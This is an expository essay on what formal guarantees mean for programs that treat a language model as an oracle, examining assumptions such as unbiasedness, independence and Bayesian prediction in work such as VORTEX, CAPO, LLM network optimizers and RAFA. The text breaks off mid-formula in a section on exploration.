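# What formal guarantees are worth when a language model is assumed to be an oracle

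## What does a theorem say when it treats a language model as an oracle?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will behave in a stated way, such as finishing its work or keeping its mistakes below some level. Computer scientists have long proved such things about ordinary programs, whose every step they can inspect. Recently they have also proved them about programs that contain a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes a written prompt and produces a written answer. An LLM's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set by training, and nobody knows how to use them to derive a general statement such as "this model answers at least 90% of tax questions correctly". Researchers who want a theorem about the whole program therefore treat the model as an oracle, which means they assume it has some property and reason from there.

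### Oracles, old and new

The word "oracle" comes from the theory of computation, and its use there is usually traced to Alan Turing's 1939 doctoral thesis. An oracle is a black box that a computer can consult. It correctly answers any question of a certain kind in a single step, and nobody has to explain how. It can even solve a problem that no program can solve, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. Oracles are useful because they isolate how one problem depends on another. If a computer with an oracle for problem B can solve problem A, then any real method for B gives a method for A. This can be proved before anyone has found a method for B.

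Unlike Turing's oracle, a language model can give different answers to the same query, and those answers may be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, therefore defines a "stochastic oracle" as a family of probability distributions, one distribution D_q for each query q. Each call draws one response from D_q, and the definition includes nothing about the model's architecture or training. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for programs that converse with models, explains that its proofs use an oracle because early speculation about which prompts would work led nowhere. It was "impossible to reason about prompts" and their likely responses in the abstract.

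The oracle in such a proof can represent something other than the model. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), it represents human judgement or other outside feedback, such as search results. Its responses are defined as independent, even when the same query is repeated, but a person asked the same question twice tends to give the same answer. The definition therefore includes a substantial assumption about people, made before the list of assumptions begins.

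### Conditional guarantees

The theorems in this literature have the form "if the model has property A, then the system has property B." Property A is the oracle assumption, and the whole statement is a conditional guarantee.

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers about the simplest example. An LLM's work must pass four stages before a piece of software counts as verified. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole pipeline takes 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023) gives a more elaborate example, a design for an agent, which is a program that uses a model to choose a series of actions. It assumes that the model's predictions are exactly those that probability theory prescribes given the data so far, that the planning is close enough to optimal, and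 that the environment satisfies two further conditions. Under these assumptions, the agent's expected regret (its total shortfall against the best policy) over T steps grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

Someone can accept both theorems and still know nothing about any real system. A theorem's practical value depends on whether the proof is valid, whether the assumption holds for the actual model, and whether the conclusion matters to the person relying on it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, and different people are competent to answer them.

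A referee can check the proof's validity by hand, or a proof assistant (a program that checks each inference) can do it, without knowing anything about any model. Whether the assumption is true is an empirical question about one model on one kind of input, and the answer can change when the provider updates the model. Dantas and colleagues remark that the assumption of constant performance "is often violated in practice".

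Cryptography offers a clear example of a valid proof that rests on a false assumption. Designers of encryption and signature schemes often prove security in an ideal world where everyone, including the attacker, can query a truly random function. They then replace that function with a published hash function such as SHA. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) showed that some schemes are provably secure in the ideal world but insecure under every possible replacement. In a toy example for a single fixed function f, an honest party receives a message m, queries the oracle on m, and reveals its secret if the answer equals f(m). A random function almost never returns f(m), so the secret is safe. If f itself replaces the oracle, the party reveals the secret every time, even though the proof contains no mistake. Canetti and colleagues call their own schemes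 "unnatural" and don't claim that the schemes in the literature fail this way, so a false oracle assumption does not always ruin the conclusion, but nobody can tell from the proof alone whether it will.

Readers most easily forget to ask whether a theorem's conclusion matters. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) use an LLM to adjust the allocation of a scarce resource, such as outreach calls to mothers in a health programme, to a planner's plain-language request. They prove, under assumptions, that the procedure settles on a Pareto-optimal trade-off, one where no other policy does better on the health objective without doing worse on the request, or the reverse. But the policy that maximises the health objective and ignores the request is ordinarily Pareto-optimal too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the trade-off the planner wanted. In their simulation, where requests took forms like "slightly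 prefer" mothers with some feature, the instruction to favour low-income mothers raised that group's share of the calls from 22% to 75%. The planner has to judge whether that increase is slight, because Pareto-optimality doesn't determine it. Xiong and Tambe allow for this, and suggest that a dissatisfied planner give feedback and run the procedure again.

### The main oracle assumptions

Seven assumptions cover most of the proofs in the field.

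| Assumption | In notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | E[ĝ] = g | The model's estimate ĝ equals the true quantity g on average |
| Optimal or near-optimal | V(π) ≥ V* − ε | The model's plan π is worth at most ε less than the best plan; ε = 0 means optimal |
| Exact Bayesian | P_model(x given D) = P_posterior(x given D) | From data D the model predicts exactly what Bayes' rule yields |
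| Constant success rate | P(attempt t succeeds, given all earlier attempts) = δ for every t | Each attempt has the same chance, whatever came before |
| Independent errors | P(calls 1 to k all wrong) = P(call 1 wrong) × … × P(call k wrong) | One wrong answer does not make another likelier |
| Bounded-error | P(wrong answer to q) ≤ β for every query q | No question is harder for the model than a stated limit |
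| Arbitrary | no condition on D_q | The model may do anything, including its worst |

These assumptions differ greatly in strictness. An unbiased model may be badly wrong on every call, as long as its errors cancel over many calls. Xiong and Tambe assume that the verbal feedback steering their procedure is unbiased or has bounded bias, and they call this their most critical assumption. The exact Bayesian assumption is far stricter because it fixes the model's whole distribution of predictions for every possible set of data. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* adopts it "for the simplicity of analysis", and an appendix discusses how to relax it, which introduces an extra error term. The same theorem also assumes that the planner is within ε of optimal, and its regret bound contains a term proportional to ε times T. A fixed ε, however small, therefore loses the √T rate, which holds only if ε shrinks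 as the run gets longer.

Papers often assume that a model's answers are independent without drawing attention to the assumption. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into many small steps and settles each one by a vote among several answers. Its error correction uses the statistical power of "independent samples from a stochastic process (here an LLM)". *LLINBO* (2025) is at the opposite extreme from all of these papers, and proves a no-harm guarantee that covers even an adversarial model.

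A careful author uses the weakest assumption that is enough for the proof. Wang orders several assumptions by logical strength and bases the paper's theorems about the cost of calls on a weak one, which is that the expected quality of the answer stays above some fixed positive number on every query. This assumption still fails if there is even one question that the model always gets completely wrong.

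### Three calls and a vote

A small example shows how much a guarantee can depend on an assumption. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and gets 10% of them wrong. Hoping to lower the error rate, a designer has the program query the model three times on each question and take the majority answer.

If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two calls err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, or when all three err, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The error rate therefore falls to 2.8%. If the calls always err together, the majority is wrong exactly when a single call would be, so the error rate stays at 10% despite the two extra calls.

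A test that scores one answer per question cannot distinguish independent errors from identical ones, because the model scores 90% in both cases. With independent errors, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong on any question, while with identical errors it is always wrong on the same 10% of questions. A model could also combine the two, always failing on 5% of the questions and erring at random on the rest often enough to bring the total error rate to 10%. Taking a vote over three calls would then reduce the error rate to about 5.8%, but more calls could not bring it below 5%.

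Independent calls to a model can all return the same wrong answer. If a program makes separate calls with fresh randomness and no shared memory, the answers to a question q are independent draws from D_q, even when D_q puts all its weight on the wrong answer. Such a question violates the bounded-error assumption, which must hold for every query. Wang combines both requirements by assuming that the model answers each query correctly with probability at least 1/2 + η and that repeated calls are independent. The majority answer from n calls is then wrong with probability at most e^(−2η²n). If a model is right 90% of the time on every question, η is 0.4, and 25 calls bring the error below 0.04%.

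Wang argues, but does not test, that LLMs fail this condition because they are open-ended systems without a fixed criterion of correctness. The argument seems unconvincing for yes/no questions with known answers, which have a clear criterion. Hard questions give a better reason. When a model answers a question correctly only 40% of the time, taking the majority of three answers lowers that to 35%. A panel of different models may not avoid the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

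### The case for doing it anyway

The best reason to prove theorems from assumptions that are so often doubtful is that an abstraction lets people compare designs before building them. Meyerson and Qiu make this argument about systems of many LLM agents in *Position* (ICML 2025). They say designers tend to divide work among agents by intuition, for instance as a manager would divide it among staff, and rarely ask what resources the division will require as the system grows. They propose the ordinary method of algorithm theory, which is to choose a primitive operation, count how often a design uses it, and see how the count grows with the size of the problem.

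The framework's basic operation is a single forward pass of the model, the computation that yields one token (a word or piece of a word). This is a much smaller unit than a whole call. A pass by a model of size m over an input of n tokens counts as mn units of computation. Each model has a "capabilities set" of tasks that it can perform reliably, and the analysis assumes that it succeeds at them. The framework also allows an "oracle decomposition", a step that splits a problem into parts in a specific way, with no account of how anyone would implement it.

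Meyerson and Qiu compare two designs for debugging a program that has k functions of l tokens each and contains b bugs. In the first, which imitates an office, a quality-assurance agent reads the program along with all its earlier versions and points out one bug, a debugging agent rewrites the entire program, and the cycle repeats. The computation required grows as m·b²·k²·l². The second design gives the agents one function at a time, and its computation grows as m·b·l². The first design therefore needs b·k² times as much computation, ignoring constant factors, which is 100,000 times as much for 100 functions and 10 bugs. This holds only if every function comes with a short, complete and correct specification. Meyerson and Qiu call that a strong and critical assumption, and see the size of the gain as a reason to find out whether LLMs can write such specifications.

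Another example compares one general model with a delegator that passes each job to one of k specialists. If the necessary size of a model grows in proportion to the number of tasks it can do, using specialists cuts the computation by a factor of k. The delegator reads only a few tokens per job, so even a huge one adds little computation, and engineers should spend their effort on shrinking the specialists.

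In a third example, a model improves a solution made of k blocks, and each rewrite leaves a given block correct with probability one half. Rewriting the whole solution at once takes 2^k attempts on average, because all the blocks must be correct in the same attempt. If the program works on one block until it is correct and then moves to the next, it needs about two attempts per block. With 20 blocks, that is about 40 rewrites of single blocks, compared with about a million rewrites of the whole solution. Both figures assume that the probability stays at one half however many attempts have failed, which is the same assumption of a constant success rate as before. If there were a block the model could never get right, neither method would finish.

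Comparisons of this kind can be more robust to a false assumption than absolute claims, because the error may affect both designs equally and leave their ranking unchanged. But only the one-function-at-a-time design depends on good specifications, so bad specifications could reverse the ranking.

Meyerson and Qiu consider three objections: that engineers would find these savings anyway, that tuning a given system for cost is good enough, and that a superintelligent AI will soon do the optimising better than people could. They think the last is the strongest. They answer it partly by citing reports from late 2024 that progress in LLMs was slowing, and this part of their answer has not held up. They also argue that even a superintelligence would have to economise on computation and would need this sort of analysis to do so, which does not depend on the pace of progress.

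The larger gap, which they point out themselves, is that their analysis leaves out the case where a model fails at its role. They also name agents with decorrelated errors as an open problem. An analysis can account for failure to some extent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, represent an algorithm as a graph of model calls and ordinary program steps, and bound the error of each step's output by a function of the errors in its inputs. In a counting task, the errors may add up. When a program merges sorted lists, the largest input error sets the bound, and when it generates several pieces of code and can recognise a correct one, the smallest does. Chen and colleagues use such bounds to predict how an algorithm will perform before it is run, and they checked their analysis against experiments. The error of the individual model call must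 still be measured or assumed. One can set it to zero in a study of cost and learn something useful, but not in a theorem about reliability or safety, which is mostly about how often the model fails and on what.

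## What follows if the model's advice is assumed to point uphill?

In many optimization systems, each call to a language model is assumed to give advice that points towards a higher score. A program shows the model a prompt, a reward function or an engineering design, along with its score. The model criticises it and writes a new version, the program scores that version, and the cycle repeats. Researchers often call such criticism a "text gradient", after the gradient in calculus, the direction in which a function rises fastest. If the rewrites behave like gradient steps, long-established theorems show that the loop converges to a good solution.

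### Noise cancels and bias does not

Suppose a program tunes a single number x, and f(x) is the loss, meaning the amount by which the score falls short of its maximum. In round k the program takes an estimate g_k of the slope of f and moves x the opposite way, which raises the score:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η_k g_k

The step size η_k controls how far x moves. The classical theorem requires only that the estimates be unbiased with bounded variance and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their sum must be infinite, so that x can move as far as necessary, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the accumulated noise dies away (η_k = 1/k satisfies both). Under mild conditions on f, x then converges to a point where the slope is zero.

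If the model's slope estimates are biased, the loop settles away from the optimum. For the loss f(x) = (μ/2)(x − x*)², where x* is the optimum and μ measures how sharply the loss curves, the true slope is μ(x − x*). If the model's estimate is always too high by b, the loop comes to rest where μ(x − x*) + b = 0. That point is b/μ away from the optimum, and the loss there is b²/(2μ). With μ = 1 and b = 0.5, the distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. A run that starts 10 above the optimum, with a constant step size of 0.1 and no noise, is 0.45 below it after 50 rounds, almost exactly 0.5 below it after 100, and still there after a million. Smaller steps don't help, and neither does averaging several calls per round, because both reduce only the noise. The same bias leaves a higher loss when the curve is flatter, reaching 1.25 at μ = 0.1.

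At the start of this run the true slope is 10, so the bias distorts it by only 5%, and progress is nearly the same as with perfect advice. Rapid early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the advice is unbiased.

Written criticism, such as "make the prompt shorter", often gives a direction for a change but not how much the change would help. If each rewrite moves one unit, in the right direction with probability q and otherwise in the wrong one, the expected progress per round is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Covering 100 units then takes about 125 rounds at q = 0.9 and about 500 at q = 0.6. At q = 0.5 the loop makes no progress on average, and below that it moves backwards on average.

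The value of q can also change during a run. In the example with bias, the estimated direction is right for the first 29 rounds and wrong after that. Someone who checked the first 30 rounds would find the advice correct 97% of the time, but the loop would still miss the optimum.

### VORTEX: written feedback as a gradient

Xiong and Tambe apply the classical theorem to their system for allocating outreach calls to mothers. In each round, an LLM assigns small bonuses for calling mothers with particular features. A conventional solver computes the best calling policy for the health objective plus the bonuses. The system then compares the outcome with the previous round's and adds feedback, such as advice to raise the bonus for mothers under 25, to the model's next prompt.

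The convergence theorem lists three assumptions. The first is that the solver always returns a globally optimal policy. The second is that the preference term, which measures how far the distribution of calls is from the one the planner wants, is convex (bowl-shaped). The third is that the written feedback is an unbiased or bounded-bias estimate of the gradient of the combined objective with respect to the bonuses, with bounded variance. Xiong and Tambe defend the third assumption in half a sentence, saying that it "is supported by the structured nature of trajectory comparisons". This seems inadequate, because a structured comparison gives the model accurate facts about the last two rounds, for example that utility fell by 1.7 and coverage rose by 5.5 points, but doesn't ensure that the change it recommends is right on average.

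The proof also does not cover the bounded bias that the assumption allows, because it models the feedback as the true gradient plus zero-mean noise. With a persistent bias, one could expect at most convergence to a region around the optimum, as in the quadratic example. The proof uses shrinking step sizes, but in the actual algorithm the LLM writes a new set of bonuses each round and nothing scales down the change. The final step, from zero slope to Pareto-optimality, assumes that the whole two-objective problem is convex, which is stronger than the listed assumption about the preference term.

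An optimal solver is also hard to combine with a gradient. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so a tiny change in a bonus will usually leave the best policy unchanged. The objective is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps where the solver switches policy. A smooth curve might approximate it well if the jumps were small, but the simulation has 800 mothers of only eight types, so a whole type can change priority at once.

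The experiments measure utility and each group's share of the calls, but not the bias of the feedback. The loop shifts calls towards the requested group more steadily than an earlier LLM-based method does. These results are good evidence that the system is useful, but they would look much the same if the feedback were moderately biased.

One published log is some evidence that the bias is not zero. The request was to favour older mothers, with a target of giving them 50% of the calls. After the first round their share had risen from 47.6% to 53.3%, so the system had already passed the target, with some loss of utility. The feedback still recommended a larger bonus for older mothers "to reach 50% coverage". If 50% was the goal, a slightly smaller bonus would have served both the target and utility, so the advice was wrong however one weighs the two. The LLM returned the same bonuses as before,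 the share came out at 54.0%, and the feedback repeated the recommendation. A single log cannot establish an average, but this looks like a systematic error, which the unbiasedness assumption rules out. Because the environment is a simulation, Xiong and Tambe could have checked the advice directly by changing each bonus a little and rerunning the solver.

### CAPO: a weaker condition on rewrites

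*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unbiased gradient with a condition better suited to text. Its method aims to improve the system prompt (the standing instructions) of an agent, such as an airline's customer-service bot, so that the agent becomes more accurate while staying within limits on, for example, unnecessary tool calls and transfers to human staff. The method keeps a pool of prompts, and in each round an LLM rewrites some of them based on their failures. A score J combines accuracy with a weighted penalty for each limit. Each weight rises while the leading prompts exceed its limit and falls while they stay within it.

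Text has no slope, so the analysis introduces a map φ that assigns every prompt a point in a continuous "surrogate" space. A rewrite from prompt s to prompt s⁺ becomes a displacement d = φ(s⁺) − φ(s), and J becomes a landscape over the space. Dong and colleagues don't construct a map with the properties the proof needs. They assume that one exists and that it makes J smooth and strongly concave, which means that the landscape has a single rounded peak. They then assume that rewrites are "gradient-related":

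E[⟨∇J, d⟩] ≥ κ‖∇J‖² − ε

The left side is the average extent to which a rewrite moves uphill. It must be at least a positive constant κ times the squared steepness of the landscape, minus an error allowance ε. A second condition limits the average squared length of a rewrite to a multiple of the squared steepness plus a constant σ². Together these imply that each rewrite changes the expected gap between a prompt's score and the best possible score as follows:

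new gap ≤ (1 − ρ) × old gap + η

Here ρ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with κ, and the residual η equals ε plus a multiple of σ². If ρ = 0.1, η = 0.02 and the initial gap is 1, the bound falls to 0.48 after 10 rewrites and 0.204 after 50, but it never goes below η/ρ = 0.2. This limit corresponds to the bias floor in the quadratic example, but it applies only to the proven bound. The real loop may do better because the pool retains the old prompt alongside the new one, so a bad rewrite does little harm.

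Theorem 6.1 covers the whole method. It bounds the selected prompt's gap by a sum that includes the residual η multiplied by p, the probability that the loop chooses its best prompt for rewriting. Other terms cover good prompts that the loop discards when it trims the pool, and mistakes due to noisy scoring. Raising p speeds up the contraction but increases the error term in proportion, so the floor stays the same. The bound reaches zero only if η does, and since η includes σ², the rewrites would have to become ever smaller as the prompt approaches the peak, which nothing in the loop makes an LLM's edits do.

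The gradient-related condition is also weak in that every rewriter satisfies it if ε can be arbitrarily large. For example, a rewriter that returns each prompt unchanged has d = 0, so it satisfies the condition with ε = κ‖∇J‖². How much the assumption requires therefore depends almost entirely on the size of ε.

Dong and colleagues did test the condition, on one rewriter that they had trained by reinforcement learning for a variant of the method called DCAPO. As the point in surrogate space they used the rewriter's hidden state (its internal activations) at the last token, and they estimated gradients from the scores of the rewrites. They report three averages:

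| Measurement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Alignment of rewrites with the estimated gradient in hidden-state space | 0.046 |
| Alignment of the rewriter's training updates with the estimated gradient in parameter space | 5.19 |
| Gain in J from the old prompt to the new one | 0.40 |

All three measurements are positive, as the assumption predicts. The gain in J is the most informative because it shows directly that rewrites helped on average. The parameter-space figure is about training the rewriter, and an update computed from a gradient estimate should align with such an estimate. Dong and colleagues state that the measurements "evaluate the sign of the alignment and do not estimate" κ or ε, so nobody can calculate a floor from them. The paper doesn't report the spread or the number of rewrites, and the average could be positive even if some directions were wrong near the peak, where errors matter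 most. It also doesn't report any of these measurements for the basic version of CAPO, which uses an untrained, off-the-shelf rewriter.

Even with a perfect rewriter, the theorem would guarantee little about the basic version's customer-service experiments, which run for at most six rounds. The overall bound includes the term D²/(2S), where D is the diameter of the set of allowed weights and S is the sum of the step sizes for updating them. With three limits, weights capped at 10, and a step size of 4, this term is 300/48, or 6.25, after six rounds. On the same scale, the difference between an agent that always fails and one that always succeeds is 1.

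The practical case for CAPO rests on its test results. On three customer-service domains and two task models, it found prompts that met every limit in all six combinations, while each of three earlier methods did so in at most one. Dong and colleagues caution that meeting every limit on the test tasks is "not a finite-sample guarantee of population feasibility", so a prompt that passed may still break a limit on average over all the tasks it will face. Some margins were tiny. In the airline domain with GPT-5-mini, for example, the agent's excess tool use was 104.9% against a limit of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 points over 20 test tasks. On a fresh set of tasks, the agent would be about as likely to exceed the limit as to meet it.

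In another experiment, they added random errors with mean zero to the cost estimates that the loop uses to adjust its weights and to decide which prompts are within the limits. Even at the lower of two noise levels, the final prompts broke a limit in two of the three domains. Such errors average out over many rounds, but the loop ran for only six.

### A convergence proof that covers random guessing

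A loop that scores every candidate accurately and keeps the better one depends much less on direction. A wrong step then costs a round but loses no ground, so in the one-unit example the expected progress is q per round instead of 2q − 1. With q = 0.4, a loop that accepts every rewrite drifts backwards by 0.2 units per round, while one that keeps the better version gains 0.4. (LLINBO's no-harm guarantee makes no assumption about direction at all.)

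*On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a loop of this kind. The task is to choose settings for a wireless network, such as each transmitter's power, when the only way to evaluate a choice is to try or simulate it. In each round the LLM sees five earlier settings with their scores and proposes five new ones. Under the "elitist" rule, the program keeps the five best of the old and new settings as the examples for the next round. The theorem states that the probability of having found a global optimum tends to 1, whatever the shape of the score function.

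The proof treats the loop as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The LLM writes numbers with finitely many digits, so the number of possible states is finite. From every state without an optimum, the loop has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching one in each round, so it eventually will. The elitist rule ensures that the loop then keeps the optimum.

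This argument does not use the model's ability to optimize. Uniform random guessing combined with the elitist rule satisfies both conditions, so it also converges to the global optimum with probability 1. In the simulations with three transmitters, each setting is three whole numbers from 0 to 999, which gives a billion combinations. If only one is optimal, five random guesses per round will take 200 million rounds on average to find it. The theorem would also hold for a model that was much worse than random, as long as it never gave the optimum a probability of zero.

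An LLM might fail even this minimal condition. Lee and colleagues offer little in its defence except the remark that the probability of a given state is "generally positive". But their own formula for two common ways of sampling an LLM's output gives zero probability to every token outside a shortlist of the most likely ones. They assume that the shortlist contains the tokens needed to write the settings, but they count every string of one to three digits as a token, 1,110 in all, and a shortlist of 50 cannot contain them all. If the shortlist always leaves out a token that the optimum requires, the loop will never find the optimum.

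A second theorem, about speed, states that the expected gap to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor each round for a specially chosen distribution of starting points. The factor is the probability of making no progress in a round from the worst non-optimal state. The theorem shows only that this factor is below 1. For the random guesser, it would be about 0.999999995.

Lee and colleagues therefore had to measure the speed. For Falcon3-7B, a small open model, their fitted curve implies that each round multiplies the gap by about 0.987, so halving it takes roughly 53 rounds. The theory also predicts that running several identical models in parallel from shared examples will multiply the rate of decline on a logarithmic scale. The predicted rates for three and five copies were 0.017 and 0.028, close to the measured rates of 0.018 and 0.027. The same law would hold for copies of a random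 guesser, though, because it follows from making more independent draws per round.

Theory and simulations both support the elitist rule well, but only the simulations give evidence that the LLM contributes something. In the three-transmitter task, the LLM with the elitist rule beat random guessing, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimization (which fits a statistical model to past scores). The LLM did worse than random guessing when the program showed it only its most recent proposals. In a harder task, choosing the number of antennas, the number of users and the transmission power, the LLM with the elitist rule started behind random guessing but was ahead of every other method by round 100.

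These tasks have only three variables, and the chance of a good proposal can fall steeply as problems grow. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) asked o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to divide power among many channels, a problem whose exact solution is known, using 30 random instances of each size. In a single attempt, Gemini gave valid answers to more than half of the instances with 170 channels, but it found no optimal answers with 190 or more channels. With 100 or more channels, o4-mini often returned a list of the wrong length. With feedback and up to five attempts, Gemini gave valid answers to over 90% of the instances with 200 channels. On a less familiar problem, finding the nearest point that satisfies a set of constraints, Gemini's rate of valid answers fell from 93.3% with 30 variables to 13.3% with 60, even with feedback.

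Guo and Bereyhi report results that bear on the chance of success per attempt, but they did not measure whether the models' revisions point in the right direction on average. Thirty failures in thirty attempts are compatible with a chance of 5%, one in a billion, or zero. Lee and colleagues' convergence theorem applies equally to a loop with a 5% chance per round, which would almost certainly succeed within 100 rounds, and to a loop with a one-in-a-billion chance, which would almost certainly fail.

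## What follows if the model is assumed to reason by Bayes' rule?

A convergence theorem that also holds for random guessing does not guarantee any particular speed. To prove that an agent learns quickly, or that it will rarely do harm, researchers assume much more about the model. They often assume that it is exactly Bayesian, meaning that it makes the predictions Bayes' rule prescribes from any data.

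Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probabilities of competing theories in the light of evidence:

P(theory given data) = P(theory) × P(data given theory) / P(data)

P(theory) is the prior, the theory's probability before the data came in, and the left side is its posterior. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and each theory has a prior of 0.5. One payout raises the posterior of the 80% theory to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. To predict the next play, a Bayesian averages the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, which is called Bayesian model averaging. After one payout, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An exactly Bayesian LLM with these priors that reads about a single play that paid out must therefore give the next play a 68% chance of paying out.

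### Why a language model might be Bayesian

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, give the main theoretical reason to expect this. They suppose that a hidden concept z, such as a topic or a task, lies behind each sequence in the training data, and that the concepts come from some prior. A prompt containing a few worked examples also comes from one such concept. If training teaches the model the true distribution of its data perfectly, its prediction is

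P(next given prompt) = Σ_z P(next given prompt and z) × P(z given prompt)

which is Bayesian model averaging. The equation is an elementary identity of probability, so it holds for any perfect predictor, and Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't depend on the structure of the network. Nearly all the work is therefore done by the word "perfectly".

A perfect predictor would learn fast. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of answers is a weighted sum over concepts, so this probability is at least the prior of the true concept z* times the probability that z* gives to the sequence. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of examples t shows that the predictor's average shortfall in log probability against someone who knew z* is at most log(1/P(z*))/t. For a concept with a prior of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.69 after 10 examples and 0.069 after 100.

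For an imperfectly trained model, the bound gains a term proportional to the training error, and more examples in the prompt don't reduce this term. The term also grows with κ, the largest factor by which any prompt can be more frequent in use than in the training data. If the training data contain no numerals, no finite κ covers a prompt that asks for 2 × 3.

### RAFA: planning from a Bayesian memory

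*Reason for Future, Act for Now* builds an agent, RAFA, on the same idea. RAFA keeps a memory of past states, actions and rewards. In its tree-search version, one instance of the LLM, prompted with the memory, proposes a few candidate actions. Another predicts the state each action would lead to, and the two repeat this for several steps. A third estimates the long-term value of each resulting sequence. RAFA takes the first action of the sequence with the highest estimate, discards the rest of the plan, stores the outcome and plans again from the new state. The LLM's weights never change, so RAFA learns only through the memory in the prompt.

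The regret theorem rests on Assumption 5.3, "posterior alignment", which is the exact Bayesian assumption applied to the LLM's predictions of the next state and reward. It doesn't make the agent optimal by itself, since the agent still has to gather data and plan. Definition 5.1 sets the standard for planning. Let Q(s, a) be the value that the planner assigns to action a in state s, and V(s) the value of the best action there. The planner is ε-optimal if

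|Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ × E[V(next state)]| ≤ ε for all s and a

where r is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. In other words, the value of each action must agree, to within ε, with its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes values for all states, meets the definition if it looks far enough ahead. With γ = 0.9 and values up to 10, an ε of 0.01 takes a look-ahead of 67 steps. The tree search in the experiments considers only the few actions that the LLM proposes, and nothing ensures that the best one is among them.

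Two further conditions concern the environment and the agent's path through it. Until the agent has gained one bit of information, the amount it could learn from any given action must not fall by more than a constant factor. And its prediction errors in states that an optimal agent would visit must not be much larger than those in the states it does visit (the constant κ in the bound below limits the ratio, and is unrelated to the κ for prompts). Under all these assumptions, the expected regret over T steps is at most a constant times

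[(κ + 1) × L × √(H_0 − H_T) × √T + ε × T + L × (H_0 − H_T)] / (1 − γ)

L is a limit on the size of the values, and H_0 − H_T is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about its environment, measured as entropy.

The √T comes from a limit on how much the agent can learn. An action is informative when the agent cannot predict its result, and the proof bounds the expected squared error at each step by a multiple of the information that the step should yield. The agent cannot gain more information than it lacked at the start, so the expected squared errors over the whole run add up to at most some number B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected errors over T steps then add up to at most √(B × T). With B = 100, this bound is 1,000 over 10,000 steps and 10,000 over a million steps, so the bound on the average error falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

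That argument fails if the error in the LLM's predictions, relative to the posterior, never shrinks. Suppose one action is worth 0.51 per step and another 0.50, and the LLM always overrates the second by 0.02. The agent loses 0.01 at every step, or 100 over 10,000 steps, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. An exact Bayesian would correct this error, but an LLM is not guaranteed to.

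The appendix that relaxes posterior alignment arrives at the same kind of linear growth. It assumes that the training data are N independent records of agents acting in environments from the same prior, and that they cover the situations RAFA will meet. It also assumes that some setting of the LLM's weights gives the exact posterior, and that training finds the best-fitting setting. The bound then gains a term proportional to

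ζ × L × √(log(|F|/δ)/N) × T

where ζ measures how well the records cover RAFA's situations, |F| is the number of models among which training chooses, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* points out that this term vanishes as N tends to infinity. For a finished model, though, N is fixed. If the main term is 10√T and the extra term 0.01 × T, the extra term is a tenth of the main one after 10,000 steps, equal to it after a million, and ten times as large after 100 million.

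The formula also gives no useful number for a real LLM. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. Getting the square root down to 0.01 would take about 800 trillion records, each containing an agent's memory at some point in a task. Bounds that count models this way tend to be very loose, so the true error may be far smaller than the bound, but someone would have to measure it.

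RAFA's test results are good. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, RAFA with GPT-4 solved 89% of the puzzles when it considered one candidate action at a time and 93% when it considered two. Tree-of-thoughts, which searches over lines of reasoning without learning from feedback, solved 73% and 81% respectively. Reflexion, which revises its attempts after mistakes, solved 21%. RAFA with a GPT-3 model completed 99% of 134 simulated household tasks, and Reflexion completed 93%.

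These results support the method of learning, planning and replanning, but they don't test posterior alignment. A program that merely avoided repeating failed attempts would also improve with feedback. One of the errors that RAFA corrected in the Game of 24 was the belief that a player may use the same number twice. A predictor that had the rules and followed Bayes' rule exactly would hardly make that mistake, so if anything the example is evidence against the assumption. The practical system also departs from the theorem, which assumes that new memories enter the planning when the entropy of the posterior has dropped by one bit. In the experiments, they enter after events such as an unexpected reward or 20 failures in a row.

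*Reason for Future, Act for Now* offers more direct evidence that LLMs predict better as the number of examples grows. GPT-4 learned to find the best of 100 slot machines from six examples, and Llama 2-7B became steadily more accurate at giving antonyms, capitals and past tenses. Almost any method of learning would show the same trend, so testing whether the model reasons by Bayes' rule requires comparing its probabilities with the exact ones, as other researchers have done.

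### Exploration and perfect judges

Even an exact posterior may not be enough. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Actions*, study a system in which an LLM sets subgoals, such as "grasp the teapot", a separate controller carries them out, and a third component describes the result in words. Training on experts' decisions teaches a perfect LLM to imitate a mixture of experts, each weighted by the posterior probability of the environment in which that expert would be right. He and colleagues construct a case in which following this advice for T episodes, with n candidate environments, costs at least

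0.5 × T × (1 − 1/n)^T

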